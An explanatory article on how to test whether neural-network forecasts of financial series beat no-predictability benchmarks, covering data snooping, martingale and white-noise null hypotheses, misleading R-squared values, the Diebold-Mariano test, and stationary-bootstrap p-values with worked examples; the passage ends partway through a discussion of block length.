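# Bootstrap tests of neural-network forecasters against a no-predictability benchmark, and the correction for comparing many models

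## Forecasts, losses and significance tests

A test of predictive ability judges whether a model's forecasts beat a simple benchmark by more than luck would explain. When the model is a neural network, the benchmark is often the forecast that would be best if nothing about the series were predictable, such as that tomorrow's exchange rate will equal today's or that tomorrow's stock return will equal the historical average. Economists developed many of these tests for financial prices, which are at most slightly predictable and which a great many people try to predict.

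White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates the danger of data snooping with a newsletter scam. A swindler mails a free stock-market newsletter to a large group of people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later, the swindler writes only to the people who got the right call and splits them in half again. If the swindler starts with 6,400 people, 100 of them will have received six correct calls after six weeks, and some will pay for the seventh. The swindler produced this record without any forecasting skill, by dropping everyone who got a wrong call. A researcher who trains a few hundred neural networks on the same prices and reports the best one is doing something similar, usually without meaning to.

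### Losses and benchmarks

A forecast is a statement made at one date about the value of a series at a later date, and here it is nearly always a single number. To test a forecasting model, researchers split the history of the series in two. They fit the model on the earlier stretch, the training data, and score its forecasts on the later stretch, the evaluation data. Scores from data not used in fitting are called out-of-sample scores. *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kuan and Liu, 1993) used 1,245 daily rates for each of five currencies against the US dollar, from March 1980 to January 1985, and held back the last 50, 100 or 150 days for evaluation. White instead refitted every model each day as new data arrived and forecast one day ahead, so these forecasts also used only past data.

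A loss function scores a forecast by turning the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Squared loss is the square of the error, and absolute loss is the error's absolute value. Squared loss gives a few large errors much more weight than absolute loss does, and it is the loss that networks are usually trained to minimize.

A loss means little by itself, because some series are harder to forecast than others and some months are calmer than others. So the model's loss needs comparing with the loss of a benchmark forecast over the same days. Write $y_t$ for the outcome in period $t$, $b_t$ for the benchmark forecast and $f_t$ for the model's forecast. Under squared loss the loss differential is

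$$d_t = (y_t - b_t)^2 - (y_t - f_t)^2,$$

the benchmark's loss minus the model's, so a positive value favours the model. The average of $d_t$ over the $n$ evaluation periods, $\bar d$, is the model's measured advantage.

Whether a model beats a benchmark can depend on the loss function. Suppose the benchmark always forecasts a return of zero, the model forecasts 0.2% on two successive days, and the market returns 1.0% on the first day and −0.5% on the second. Under squared loss, the differentials (benchmark loss minus model loss) are $1.00 - 0.64 = 0.36$ and $0.25 - 0.49 = -0.24$, so the model wins by an average of $0.06$. Under absolute loss, they are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, so the two forecasts tie.

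In finance, differences in forecast accuracy are tiny. White searched 3,654 linear models for the best one-day-ahead forecaster of S&P 500 returns and compared it with a benchmark containing only a constant. The best model had a root mean squared error of 0.6373% a day, compared with 0.6410% for the benchmark.

### Neural networks as forecasters

A neural network is a flexible formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, inside it. The small feedforward networks that economists tried in the 1990s take the last few values of a series, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and compute

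$$f = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{q} \beta_i \, \Psi\!\left(\gamma_{i0} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_{ij} x_j\right).$$

Each of the $q$ hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function $\Psi$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of the results, and the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s are the weights. With no hidden units, the formula reduces to the constant $\beta_0$, which is one form of the no-predictability benchmark.

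Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss on the training data. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate almost any reasonable relationship between past and future as closely as one likes. This flexibility also lets it fit chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. Kraehenbuehl and Osterrieder (2022), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis for Bitcoin in the context of neural networks*, trained a network to predict whether Bitcoin would rise or fall the next day. As they increased the number of input series from one to six, accuracy on the training data rose steadily from 54.6% to 61.0%, while accuracy on the evaluation data fluctuated between 51.9% and 53.0%. When they fed the network random numbers instead of market data, its accuracy was 52.5%.

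A check showed that the network could learn a strong relationship, so the result was not due to a network too weak to learn anything. Given the same day's return on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that moves closely with Bitcoin, the network identified Bitcoin's direction correctly 80.5% of the time.

Random starting weights add a second source of luck. Kraehenbuehl and Osterrieder trained each version of their network 50 times, changing only the starting weights. For one set of inputs, the best run was right on 54.5% of the evaluation days and the worst on 49%. They warned that one could rerun the model until a lucky start turned up, so they reported averages over all 50 runs.

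How much a network's random starting weights matter seems to depend on the series. In *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping*, LeBaron and Weigend forecast trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange, which is far more predictable than price. They drew 2,523 random divisions of the data into training and evaluation sets, and separately trained 697 networks with random sizes and starting weights on a single division. Scores varied much more across divisions than across networks. A simple linear model did well and badly on the same divisions as the networks, so it makes sense to score a model and its benchmark on the same days and use the difference between their scores. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) studied networks whose internal weights stay at their random starting values. The random start hardly affected accuracy averaged over many series, but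 it changed the forecasts for single series and occasionally produced a large error.

A network's designer chooses the inputs, the number of past values, the number of hidden units and the length of training, and each choice gives a different forecaster. Kuan and Liu tried thirty combinations of one to six past values and two to six hidden units. They drew ten sets of random starting weights, started from the set with the lowest error, and kept the three best networks according to a criterion computed from the training data alone. Their networks had between 7 and 49 weights, counting from the formula above.

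Current forecasting networks are much larger, and pretrained time-series models have tens to hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026). Their makers train them once, on a large and mixed collection of series. A user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without changing the weights, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports results on GIFT-Eval, a public collection of 97 forecasting tasks. It gives each model's loss as a fraction of the loss from a seasonal-naive benchmark, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. The pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.485 and 0.490, against 0.912 for a standard automatic statistical method. Chen and Wang caution against presuming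 that these large gains on general-purpose tasks carry over to financial series.

A pretrained model used as is has no random start, but the user still has to choose the model, how much history to supply, and whether to adjust the weights to the series instead. Laglil and colleagues found that this adjustment consistently helped. The training collection may already contain the outcomes that the model is supposed to forecast, in which case the evaluation data are not out-of-sample. Chen and Wang recommend scoring pretrained models on outcomes dated after their training data end.

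### Coin tosses and p-values

Suppose a network forecasts only the direction of an exchange rate and is right on 59 of 100 evaluation days. Kuan and Liu tested such forecasts against the null hypothesis that the forecaster is right half the time, like someone calling tosses of a fair coin. A null hypothesis is the claim that a test sets out to reject. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed. A fair coin gives 59 or more heads in 100 tosses about 4.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.044. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and call the result significant. This does not mean there is a 95.6% chance that the network has skill, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that it has none.

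The size of a test is the chance that it rejects a true null hypothesis. A rule that rejects at 59 or more correct calls out of 100 has a size of 4.4%. The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how much skill there is to detect. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 55%, which would be a valuable edge in a currency market, reaches 59 correct calls in 100 days only about 24% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the same forecaster passes the corresponding threshold about 93% of the time.

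Short evaluation periods therefore have little power to detect a real edge. With 22 days, significance takes 16 correct calls, and the forecaster that is right 55% of the time reaches that about 7% of the time. When power is that low, the results that do reach significance tend to be inflated by luck. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited one of their own earlier results. A network with a simulated quantum circuit as one of its layers had appeared to do well at ranking Tokyo shares over 22 days, but its advantage was no longer significant when they scored it again over 241 days.

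The benchmark for direction forecasts also has to account for how often the price rose. In the Bitcoin experiment it rose on 318 of the 598 evaluation days, so always predicting "up" would have been right 53.2% of the time. The luckiest of the 50 runs has a p-value of about 0.014 against a fair coin, but it was right on only eight more days than "always up". Kuan and Liu's direction forecasts may have a similar problem. They were right about 60% of the time for four of the five currencies, often significantly so, but the dollar was rising through most of the evaluation period, and always predicting a stronger dollar may well have beaten 50% too. Their three evaluation periods also overlap, so the many significant percentages in their tables are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. On squared loss, none of their networks was significantly better than the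 no-change forecast.

A test on loss differentials follows the same logic. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of $d_t$ is zero or less, and the p-value is the chance of an average at least as large as $\bar d$ if the model has no true advantage. The chance of 59 heads from a fair coin can be calculated directly, but nobody knows in advance how much a particular network's average loss differential on a particular series varies by chance. The bootstrap estimates that variation by resampling the data.

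Out-of-sample scoring prevents a network from fitting accidents in the evaluation data, but a researcher can still score many models on those data and report the winner. If thirty forecasters with no skill each make 100 forecasts by tossing a coin, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of them gets 59 or more right. White called this reuse of data "data snooping" and noted that it is hard to avoid with time series because there is usually only one history to work with. White tested 3,654 models of the S&P 500 on 758 days outside their training data. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only one tried, a result some researchers would call borderline. When White accounted for the whole search, the p-value was 0.367.

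## What "no predictability" means

"No predictability" can mean that the past gives no information at all about the next change in a series, that it gives no information about the average next change, or only that past changes are uncorrelated with the next one. Which of these holds determines the right benchmark and whether a neural network could find anything to predict.

### Three null hypotheses

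Let $P_t$ be the level of a series, such as an exchange rate, and let $y_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$ be its change. Under the strictest null hypothesis, the changes are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each change is drawn from the same distribution regardless of earlier changes, so the past does not help predict its average, its likely size or any other feature.

A weaker null hypothesis is that the changes are martingale differences:

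$$E(y_t \mid I_{t-1}) = 0.$$

Here $I_{t-1}$ is the information available at the end of period $t-1$, and the left-hand side is the conditional mean, the expected value of the next change given that information. The past may still help predict other things, such as the size of the change.

The weakest null hypothesis is that the changes are white noise, meaning that they have a constant mean and variance and each one is uncorrelated with every earlier one, so $\operatorname{cov}(y_t, y_{t-j}) = 0$ for every $j \geq 1$. If the average change is a nonzero constant $\mu$, all three definitions apply to $y_t - \mu$.

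Hong and Lee (2003), in *Inference on Predictability of Foreign Exchange Rates via Generalized Spectrum and Nonlinear Time Series Models*, call a series a random walk when its changes are IID and a martingale when its changes are martingale differences. Many other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

IID changes with mean zero are always martingale differences, because the past cannot shift their average. Martingale differences with a constant, finite variance are always white noise. To see why, take any earlier change $y_{t-j}$. It is already known at the end of period $t-1$, so

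$$E(y_t\, y_{t-j}) = E\big[y_{t-j}\, E(y_t \mid I_{t-1})\big] = 0.$$

Neither implication works in reverse. Hong and Lee illustrate the gap between white noise and martingale differences with the process

$$y_t = b\, e_{t-1} e_{t-2} + e_t,$$

where the shocks $e_t$ are IID with mean zero and variance 1. The covariance of neighbouring changes is the expected value of

$$(b\, e_{t-1} e_{t-2} + e_t)(b\, e_{t-2} e_{t-3} + e_{t-1}).$$

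Multiplying out gives four terms: $b^2 e_{t-1} e_{t-2}^2 e_{t-3}$, $b\, e_{t-1}^2 e_{t-2}$, $b\, e_t e_{t-2} e_{t-3}$ and $e_t e_{t-1}$. Each contains at least one shock that appears only once. The shocks are independent and average zero, so every term has an expected value of zero. The same is true of changes two periods apart, and changes three or more periods apart have no shocks in common. All the autocorrelations are therefore zero, and the series is white noise.

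Yet the conditional mean, given the past shocks, is $b\, e_{t-1} e_{t-2}$. When the last two shocks had the same sign and $b$ is positive, the next change is positive on average. With $b = 0.5$, a forecast of zero has a mean squared error of $1 + b^2 = 1.25$, and a forecaster who knew the past shocks could lower it to 1. No linear combination of past changes does better than the zero forecast, because changes at different dates have zero covariance.

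A forecaster sees past changes but not past shocks. *On the invertibility of time series models* (Granger and Andersen, 1978) showed that for some nonlinear models the shocks cannot be worked out from the changes. This matters little in the example, because the product of the last two changes helps predict the next one: $E(y_t\, y_{t-1}\, y_{t-2}) = b$, which would be zero if the changes were martingale differences. With $b = 0.5$ and normally distributed shocks, the forecast $0.23\, y_{t-1} y_{t-2}$ has a mean squared error of about 1.14, which is 9% less than the error from always forecasting zero. A network with two past changes as inputs can approximate that product.

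Dominguez and Lobato (2003), in *Testing the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, point out that tests using only autocorrelations cannot detect such a pattern reliably, even with unlimited data. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, built a test from a neural network. The test fits a linear model and feeds its inputs through 10 or 20 hidden units with random weights. If the units' outputs are correlated with the linear model's errors, the linear model has missed a nonlinear pattern.

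Exchange-rate changes may be predictable from their own past even when they are not autocorrelated. Hong and Lee studied weekly changes in five currencies against the US dollar from 1975 to 1998. At the 5% level, they could not reject zero autocorrelation for four of the currencies, but they rejected the martingale-difference hypothesis for all five.

Their test can also miss predictability, because it checks whether the average of $y_t$ depends on one past change at a time. In the example process, if the shocks are symmetric around zero, the average of $y_t$ depends on $y_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-2}$ together but not on either alone. A network whose only input was the last change could not detect this dependence either. Any conclusion that a series is unpredictable therefore applies only to a particular set of information $I_{t-1}$, which can also include other series, such as interest rates.

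### Predictable volatility

Calm days tend to follow calm days in financial markets, and turbulent days tend to follow turbulent ones. This makes the size of the next change partly predictable, but it need not make the average predictable. A standard model of such volatility clustering, which Hong and Lee used in their simulations, is

$$y_t = \sigma_t e_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.1 + 0.2\, y_{t-1}^2 + 0.7\, \sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

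where the $e_t$ are IID with mean zero and variance 1. The long-run average of $\sigma_t^2$ is 1. If $\sigma_{t-1}^2$ was 1 and the last change was zero, the variance of the next change is 0.8. If the last change was 3, it is 2.6. But $\sigma_t$ is known one period ahead, so $E(y_t \mid I_{t-1}) = \sigma_t E(e_t) = 0$ in both cases, and the best forecast of the change is still zero. The changes are martingale differences but not IID. A network could forecast their squares with some success, while no network could forecast the changes themselves.

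Rejecting the IID hypothesis for a series of returns may therefore show only that volatility clusters. Tests that assume IID returns can also reject far too often when the question is whether the mean is predictable. Hong (2009), in *Inferences on Conditional Mean Dynamics and Tests of the Martingale Hypothesis*, simulated series of 1,000 martingale differences with changing volatility. At the 5% level, a test of zero autocorrelation that assumed IID data rejected the null hypothesis for 50% to 65% of the series, depending on a setting of the test, while a version that allowed for changing volatility rejected it for about 6%. Shuffling returns to create artificial data without predictability raises the same problem, because it also destroys the volatility clustering.

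### Which benchmark each null implies

Under squared loss, the best forecast is the conditional mean. For any forecast $f$ made from the information $I_{t-1}$,

$$E\big[(y_t - f)^2 \mid I_{t-1}\big] = \operatorname{var}(y_t \mid I_{t-1}) + \big(E(y_t \mid I_{t-1}) - f\big)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero when $f$ equals the conditional mean. If the changes are IID or martingale differences around a constant $\mu$, the best forecast is $\mu$ for the next change and $P_{t-1} + \mu$ for the next level. When $\mu$ is zero, the best forecast is no change. If the changes are merely white noise, $\mu$ is the best linear forecast, and a nonlinear one may beat it.

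The best forecast depends on how forecasts are scored. Under absolute loss, it is the conditional median, which can be predictable even when the mean is not. Suppose that on some days the price has a 90% chance of falling by 0.1 and a 10% chance of rising by 0.9, that on other days it has a 90% chance of rising by 0.1 and a 10% chance of falling by 0.9, and that past data can be used to tell which kind of day is coming. A forecaster who knows the kind of day can predict the direction correctly 90% of the time, but trading on that prediction earns nothing on average because the expected change is zero every day.

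The average change $\mu$, also called the drift, is unknown. A researcher can assume it is zero, which gives the no-change benchmark, or estimate it from past data, which gives the historical mean. Kuan and Liu compared their networks with the no-change benchmark, while White used an estimated constant, as did Hong and Lee. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the changes, the no-change forecast has an expected squared loss of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. The average of $R$ past independent changes has an expected squared loss of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/R$, because the estimate is uncertain. The historical mean therefore has the lower expected loss only when $R$ exceeds $(\sigma/\mu)^2$.

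For daily stock prices, the historical mean needs years of data to become more accurate than the no-change forecast. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the closing level of the S&P 500 one day ahead over 966 trading days, from September 2021 to July 2025. The index rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000, or roughly 1.55 points a day, while the root mean squared error of the no-change forecast was 53.16 points. At those values, the historical mean needs about 1,200 trading days of data, or nearly five years.

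The drift matters more over longer horizons. Knowing it exactly would reduce the mean squared error of a one-day forecast by less than 0.1%. Over 250 days the drift adds up to nearly 390 points, and knowing it would reduce the error of a level forecast by about 18%. A network's formula contains a constant, so it can learn the drift in training and then beat "no change" at long horizons without predicting any variation in the changes. Comparing the network with the historical mean helps to show whether it predicts more than the drift.

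### Why forecasts of price levels look accurate

Many studies train networks to forecast the price itself and report how closely the forecasts match actual prices. A common measure is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to the variance of the series over the evaluation period. An R-squared of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always forecasting the series' average over that period. On a random walk, a forecaster with no skill gets an R-squared close to 1.

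Take a random walk of $n = 1{,}000$ steps, each with mean zero and variance 1. The no-change forecast misses by exactly one step each time, so its mean squared error is about 1. The levels, however, wander far from their average. The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. On a random walk, the expected squared difference between the levels at two dates equals the number of steps between them, and two dates picked at random are about $n/3$ steps apart on average. The expected variance of the levels is therefore

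$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n}{3} = \frac{n}{6} \approx 167,$$

and the R-squared of the no-change forecast is about $1 - 1/167 = 0.994$. The variance differs a lot from one random walk to another, but in nine cases out of ten the R-squared falls between about 0.97 and 0.998. It also rises with the length of the evaluation period, roughly as $1 - 6/n$, although the forecasts get no better.

Real prices behave much the same way. In Sitaula and Opitz's evaluation period, the correlation between the no-change forecast and the actual index was 0.9973. They tested five linear models and 24 designs of recurrent network (networks that read a series one step at a time), training each network design 30 times from different starting weights. All had correlations between 0.9967 and 0.9972, so on a chart any of these forecasts would almost overlap the index. But none of the 29 models had a lower average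 root mean squared error than the no-change forecast, whose error was 53.16 points, compared with 53.97 for the best model.

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) reports R-squared values between 0.956 and 0.984 for models built from decision trees that forecast the closing price of an S&P 500 fund over 800 days. The formula above gives an expected R-squared of about 0.99 for a no-change forecast on a random walk of that length, so these values alone are not evidence of skill.

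Sitaula and Opitz also warn against scoring forecasts on smoothed prices, a practice they found in published studies. Smoothing removes much of the daily noise that makes prices hard to forecast, so the network is scored on an easier series that nobody can trade. They estimate that smoothing the evaluation data, reporting only the best of many training runs and leaving out the no-change benchmark can together turn an error of about 55 points into a reported error of about 34 that looks like a large success.

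Scoring prices instead of price changes does not affect a loss differential. A price forecast is yesterday's price plus a forecast of the change, so its error is the same either way, and so is its advantage over a no-change forecast. R-squared does depend on the choice, and for White's best model of the S&P 500 it would be only about 0.01 on returns. Rank correlations can also mislead, because within a single day the ranks of forecast and actual prices can be positively correlated under a random walk. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) shows that ranking forecasts and outcomes against the same reference observations can add association that does not reflect skill.

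### Predictability, forecasting success and profit

A series can have a predictable mean even when a particular network fails to beat the benchmark. One reason is that the network has to estimate its weights from limited data. In ordinary linear regression, each estimated coefficient adds roughly $\sigma^2/R$ to the expected squared loss, where $R$ is the number of training observations. If the same rule held for Kuan and Liu's largest network, with 49 weights and about 1,100 training days, the network would need to explain about 4.5% of the variance of the changes to match the benchmark. Hong also suggests that the pattern may change between the training and evaluation periods. Hong and Lee found predictability in the full sample, but their forecasts often did not have significantly lower squared errors.

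A test may also lack the power to detect a real difference. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten networks for each of their two best designs and tested the loss differentials against the no-change forecast. The p-values were 0.178 and 0.250, and the no-change forecast was slightly better both times. They attribute these results to having too little data to distinguish the forecasts, and don't take them as evidence that the networks were as good as the benchmark.

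Beating a benchmark is good evidence of predictability only if the benchmark is the right one. If the conditional mean is a constant $\mu$, no forecast can have a lower expected squared loss than $\mu$. A network can still have a lower expected loss than a "no change" forecast by learning the drift, or than a poorly estimated historical mean by forecasting closer to $\mu$.

Predictability doesn't guarantee a trading profit, because trading costs money. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and 1% of their variance is predictable, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1%. If these forecasts are normally distributed and buying and selling again costs 0.1%, the forecast rise or fall exceeds the cost on about a third of days. If the cost is 0.3%, the forecast exceeds it less than once a year. Predictability also doesn't show that a market is inefficient. Investors may demand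 a higher expected return in risky times, and Hong and Lee cite a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which rational investors set prices that do not follow a martingale.

Profit is also possible without predictability in the mean. Holding an asset with a positive drift earns money on average, and a trader who can forecast volatility may profit by trading options, whose value depends on volatility.

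A forecaster can make money even if it does worse than the benchmark on squared loss. Suppose the conditional mean of the return is +0.1 on half of the days and −0.1 on the others, the remaining variance is 1, and a network forecasts +0.5 on the first group of days and −0.5 on the second. Its expected squared loss is 1.16, compared with 1.01 for always forecasting zero. But its forecasts always have the same sign as the conditional mean, so trading one unit in the forecast direction earns 0.1 a day on average before costs. Hong and Lee found it easier to beat their benchmark on trading returns and direction than on squared or absolute error, though they ignored transaction costs.

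## How resampling gives a p-value for one forecaster

A test of one model starts from its loss differentials, $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and their average $\bar d$. Take a made-up evaluation period of eight days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss differential | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The model beat the benchmark on five days, lost on two and tied on one. Its average advantage is 0.15.

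### The Diebold-Mariano test

An average of 0.15 means little until one knows how much such averages vary by chance. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed tests built on this variation. The best known divides the average by an estimate of its standard error, which is the standard deviation that the average would have over many repetitions of the evaluation:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega / n}}, \qquad \hat\omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_k.$$

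Here $h$ is the number of periods ahead that the model forecasts, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials $k$ periods apart. If the true advantage is zero and $n$ is large, $DM$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time.

For one-day-ahead forecasts the sum is empty and $\hat\omega$ is the variance. The covariances matter at longer horizons because the forecast periods overlap. Five-day forecasts made on successive days share four of their five days, so a single surprise affects several differentials in a row.

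The test allows loss functions other than squared error, including asymmetric ones, and forecast errors that are biased, non-normal and correlated over time. But the loss differentials should have roughly the same statistical properties throughout the evaluation period, because the test uses one average and one variance for all of it.

In the example, the variance is 0.0525 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0525/8} = 0.081$, so $DM = 1.85$. The normal distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.032, but eight days are too few to rely on it because the variance is itself a rough estimate. For one-step forecasts, the 1997 correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies the statistic by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ and compares the result with a t distribution, which has fatter tails. The statistic falls to 1.73 and the p-value rises to 0.063, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

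This correction is the default in *4Cast Lab* (Gogas 2026), a free forecasting program. The program reports a two-sided p-value, which counts large differences in either direction and would be 0.127 here. A one-sided p-value suits a test of whether the model beats the benchmark.

The variance estimate can also be negative. If the eight differentials came from two-day-ahead forecasts, the formula would add twice the covariance between neighbouring days, which is −0.0303. The estimate would then be $0.0525 - 0.0606 = -0.008$, which has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that this often happens with multi-step forecasts at the sample sizes researchers use. One remedy they examined is using estimators that are always positive.

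Either kind of p-value is valid for a single model only if the researcher chose that model without looking at the evaluation data. Gogas's program therefore picks both the model and the benchmark using only the training period.

### Redrawing the differentials

The bootstrap uses simulation to estimate how much an average varies by chance. In the original version, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, the researcher draws $n$ observations at random from the original $n$, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some observations usually appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher averages the new sample, repeats the procedure many times, and uses the spread of the averages to estimate how much $\bar d$ varies by chance.

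The bootstrap resamples the loss differentials and keeps the forecasts fixed. This involves no retraining, so a thousand resamples take a fraction of a second. If the network was trained only once, the p-value applies to that network with those weights. Testing whether the training procedure would produce a good network again requires retraining the network in each resample.

If the researcher refits the model as new data arrive, errors in its estimated weights could add variation that the resampling does not capture. White proved that this variation is negligible in large samples if either small errors in the weights have no first-order effect on the expected loss differential or the evaluation period is short compared with the training period. The proof also assumes that the weights converge to fixed values as data accumulate, which is reasonable for linear regression but doubtful for a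 network whose final weights differ with each random start.

Efron's version assumes independent observations. Drawing days one at a time scrambles their order, which destroys any correlation between neighbouring days. The usual remedy is to draw whole blocks of consecutive days. In the moving-block bootstrap, which Hans Künsch introduced in 1989, all blocks have the same length. With eight days and blocks of three, there are six possible blocks, starting on days 1 to 6. Day 1 appears in only one of them and day 3 in three, so days near the ends are drawn too rarely.

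The statisticians Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano proposed a version with blocks of random length in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). It works as follows:

1. Choose a restart probability $q$, greater than 0 and at most 1.
2. Pick one of the $n$ days at random, with equal chances, and write down its differential.
3. With probability $q$, pick a new day at random. Otherwise, take the day after the last one, treating day 1 as the day after day $n$.
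4. Repeat step 3 until there are $n$ differentials, and call their average $\bar d^*$.
5. Compute $\sqrt n\,(\bar d^* - \bar d)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $B$ resamples, and compare the results with $\sqrt n\,\bar d$.

Running the first four steps on the example might produce days 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 7, 8, 1. The first block starts on day 3 and lasts three days, the second starts on day 1 and lasts two, and the third starts on day 7 and wraps around from day 8 to day 1. The redrawn differentials are 0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4, which average 0.1375. Step 5 gives $\sqrt 8 \times (0.1375 - 0.15) = -0.035$, well below the observed value of $\sqrt 8 \times 0.15 = 0.424$. Multiplying by $\sqrt n$ scales both numbers by the same factor, so it does not affect the p-value.

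A block has length $k$ with probability $q(1-q)^{k-1}$, so the average length is $1/q$. With $q = 0.1$, blocks last ten days on average, but one in ten lasts a single day and about one in eight lasts more than twenty. Because of the wrap-around, every day is equally likely to appear, and the resampled averages centre exactly on $\bar d$. Random lengths make the resampled series stationary, meaning its statistical properties are the same at every position. Fixed lengths would not, because the joins between blocks would always fall in the same places.

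### Recentring

Step 5 subtracts the observed average from the resampled one because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model has no true advantage. The model's average advantage in the data was 0.15, so the resampled averages cluster around 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 centers them on zero without changing their spread. The null hypothesis also allows the model to be worse than the benchmark, but the test assumes a true advantage of exactly zero because that case is the hardest to distinguish from a real advantage.

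The example is small enough to calculate the effect of recentring exactly. With $q = 1$, the days are independent draws, and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, equally likely resamples. A recentred average is at least as large as the observed one when $\bar d^* \geq 0.30$, which happens in 632,539 resamples, or 3.8%. Without recentring, the condition is $\bar d^* \geq 0.15$, which 53% of resamples meet.

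A p-value calculated without recentring stays near one half however good the model is. If the model's advantage were larger by 10 every day, the observed average and all the resampled averages would rise by 10, and the p-value would still be 0.53. The mistake makes the test almost useless, and it is easy to overlook because the output looks like an ordinary non-significant result.

Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, demonstrated a similar error on 20 temperature readings with an average of 454.6 degrees. Using 499 resamples, they tested the null hypothesis that the true mean was 440, which is 14.6 degrees below that average. When they measured each resampled average's distance from 440, the difference had to exceed 21.0 degrees to be significant at the 5% level, so they could not reject the hypothesis. When they measured the distance from 454.6,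 the threshold was 7.4 degrees, and they rejected it. They also showed that the first method loses power as the true mean moves further from the null value, when rejection should become easier.

Hall and Wilson's second guideline is to divide each resample's recentred average by a standard error computed from that resample, and to divide the observed average by a standard error computed from the original data. This allows for the possibility that the data understate the true variation. The 3.8% in the example does not make this allowance, so it is close to the uncorrected Diebold-Mariano p-value of 0.032 and well below the corrected 0.063. Hall and Wilson found that the guideline matters mainly for borderline results.

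### Counting resamples

Suppose that $b$ of the $B$ recentred resamples are at least as large as the observed value. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

If 37 of 999 resampled statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(37+1)/(999+1) = 0.038$. The simpler ratio $37/999$ is slightly too small.

The extra 1s come from counting the observed value along with the resampled ones. If the null hypothesis is true and the resampled values behave like draws from the same distribution as the observed value, then the observed value is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ values. The chance that $b$ or fewer resampled values are at least as large as the observed value is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give this argument for simulations that draw exactly from the null distribution. A bootstrap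 draws from an estimate of that distribution, so the p-value can still be inaccurate if the estimate is poor.

They also worked out how often a test based on $b/B$ rejects a true null hypothesis. With 20 resamples and a 5% level, the rate is 9.5%. With 1,000 resamples it is 5.1%, which is harmless, but at a 0.1% level the same test rejects twice as often as it should. The problem gets worse when someone runs many tests. In their genetics example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random reshufflings each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect.

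A bootstrap p-value of exactly zero would mean that chance could not produce a result as good as the observed one, and a finite number of resamples cannot show that. The formula's smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or 0.001 with 999 resamples. When software prints "p = 0.000", it has either rounded a small number or used $b/B$. White's simplest formula, the share of resampled values above the observed one, can also give zero.

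The p-value also varies with the random numbers used. If infinitely many resamples would give a p-value of 0.05, its standard error is about 0.01 with 499 resamples and about 0.002 with 9,999. White suggested 500 or 1,000 resamples, but when the forecasts are fixed there is now little reason to use so few.

### Choosing the block length

Suppose that each differential has a correlation of 0.7 with the one before it, and that the correlation fades geometrically with distance. The variance of the average is then 5.7 times what it would be for independent data. A bootstrap that redraws single days does not reproduce this correlation, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time in large samples. With a correlation of 0.1, the rate is about 7%. If neighbouring differentials are negatively correlated, the test rejects too rarely. More data do not help, because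 the independent bootstrap's estimate converges to the wrong variance, as Politis (2003) explains in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*.

One-day-ahead forecasts of returns usually involve little such correlation. If the benchmark always forecasts zero, the loss differential under squared loss is

$$d_t = y_t^2 - (y_t - f_t)^2 = 2 f_t y_t - f_t^2.$$

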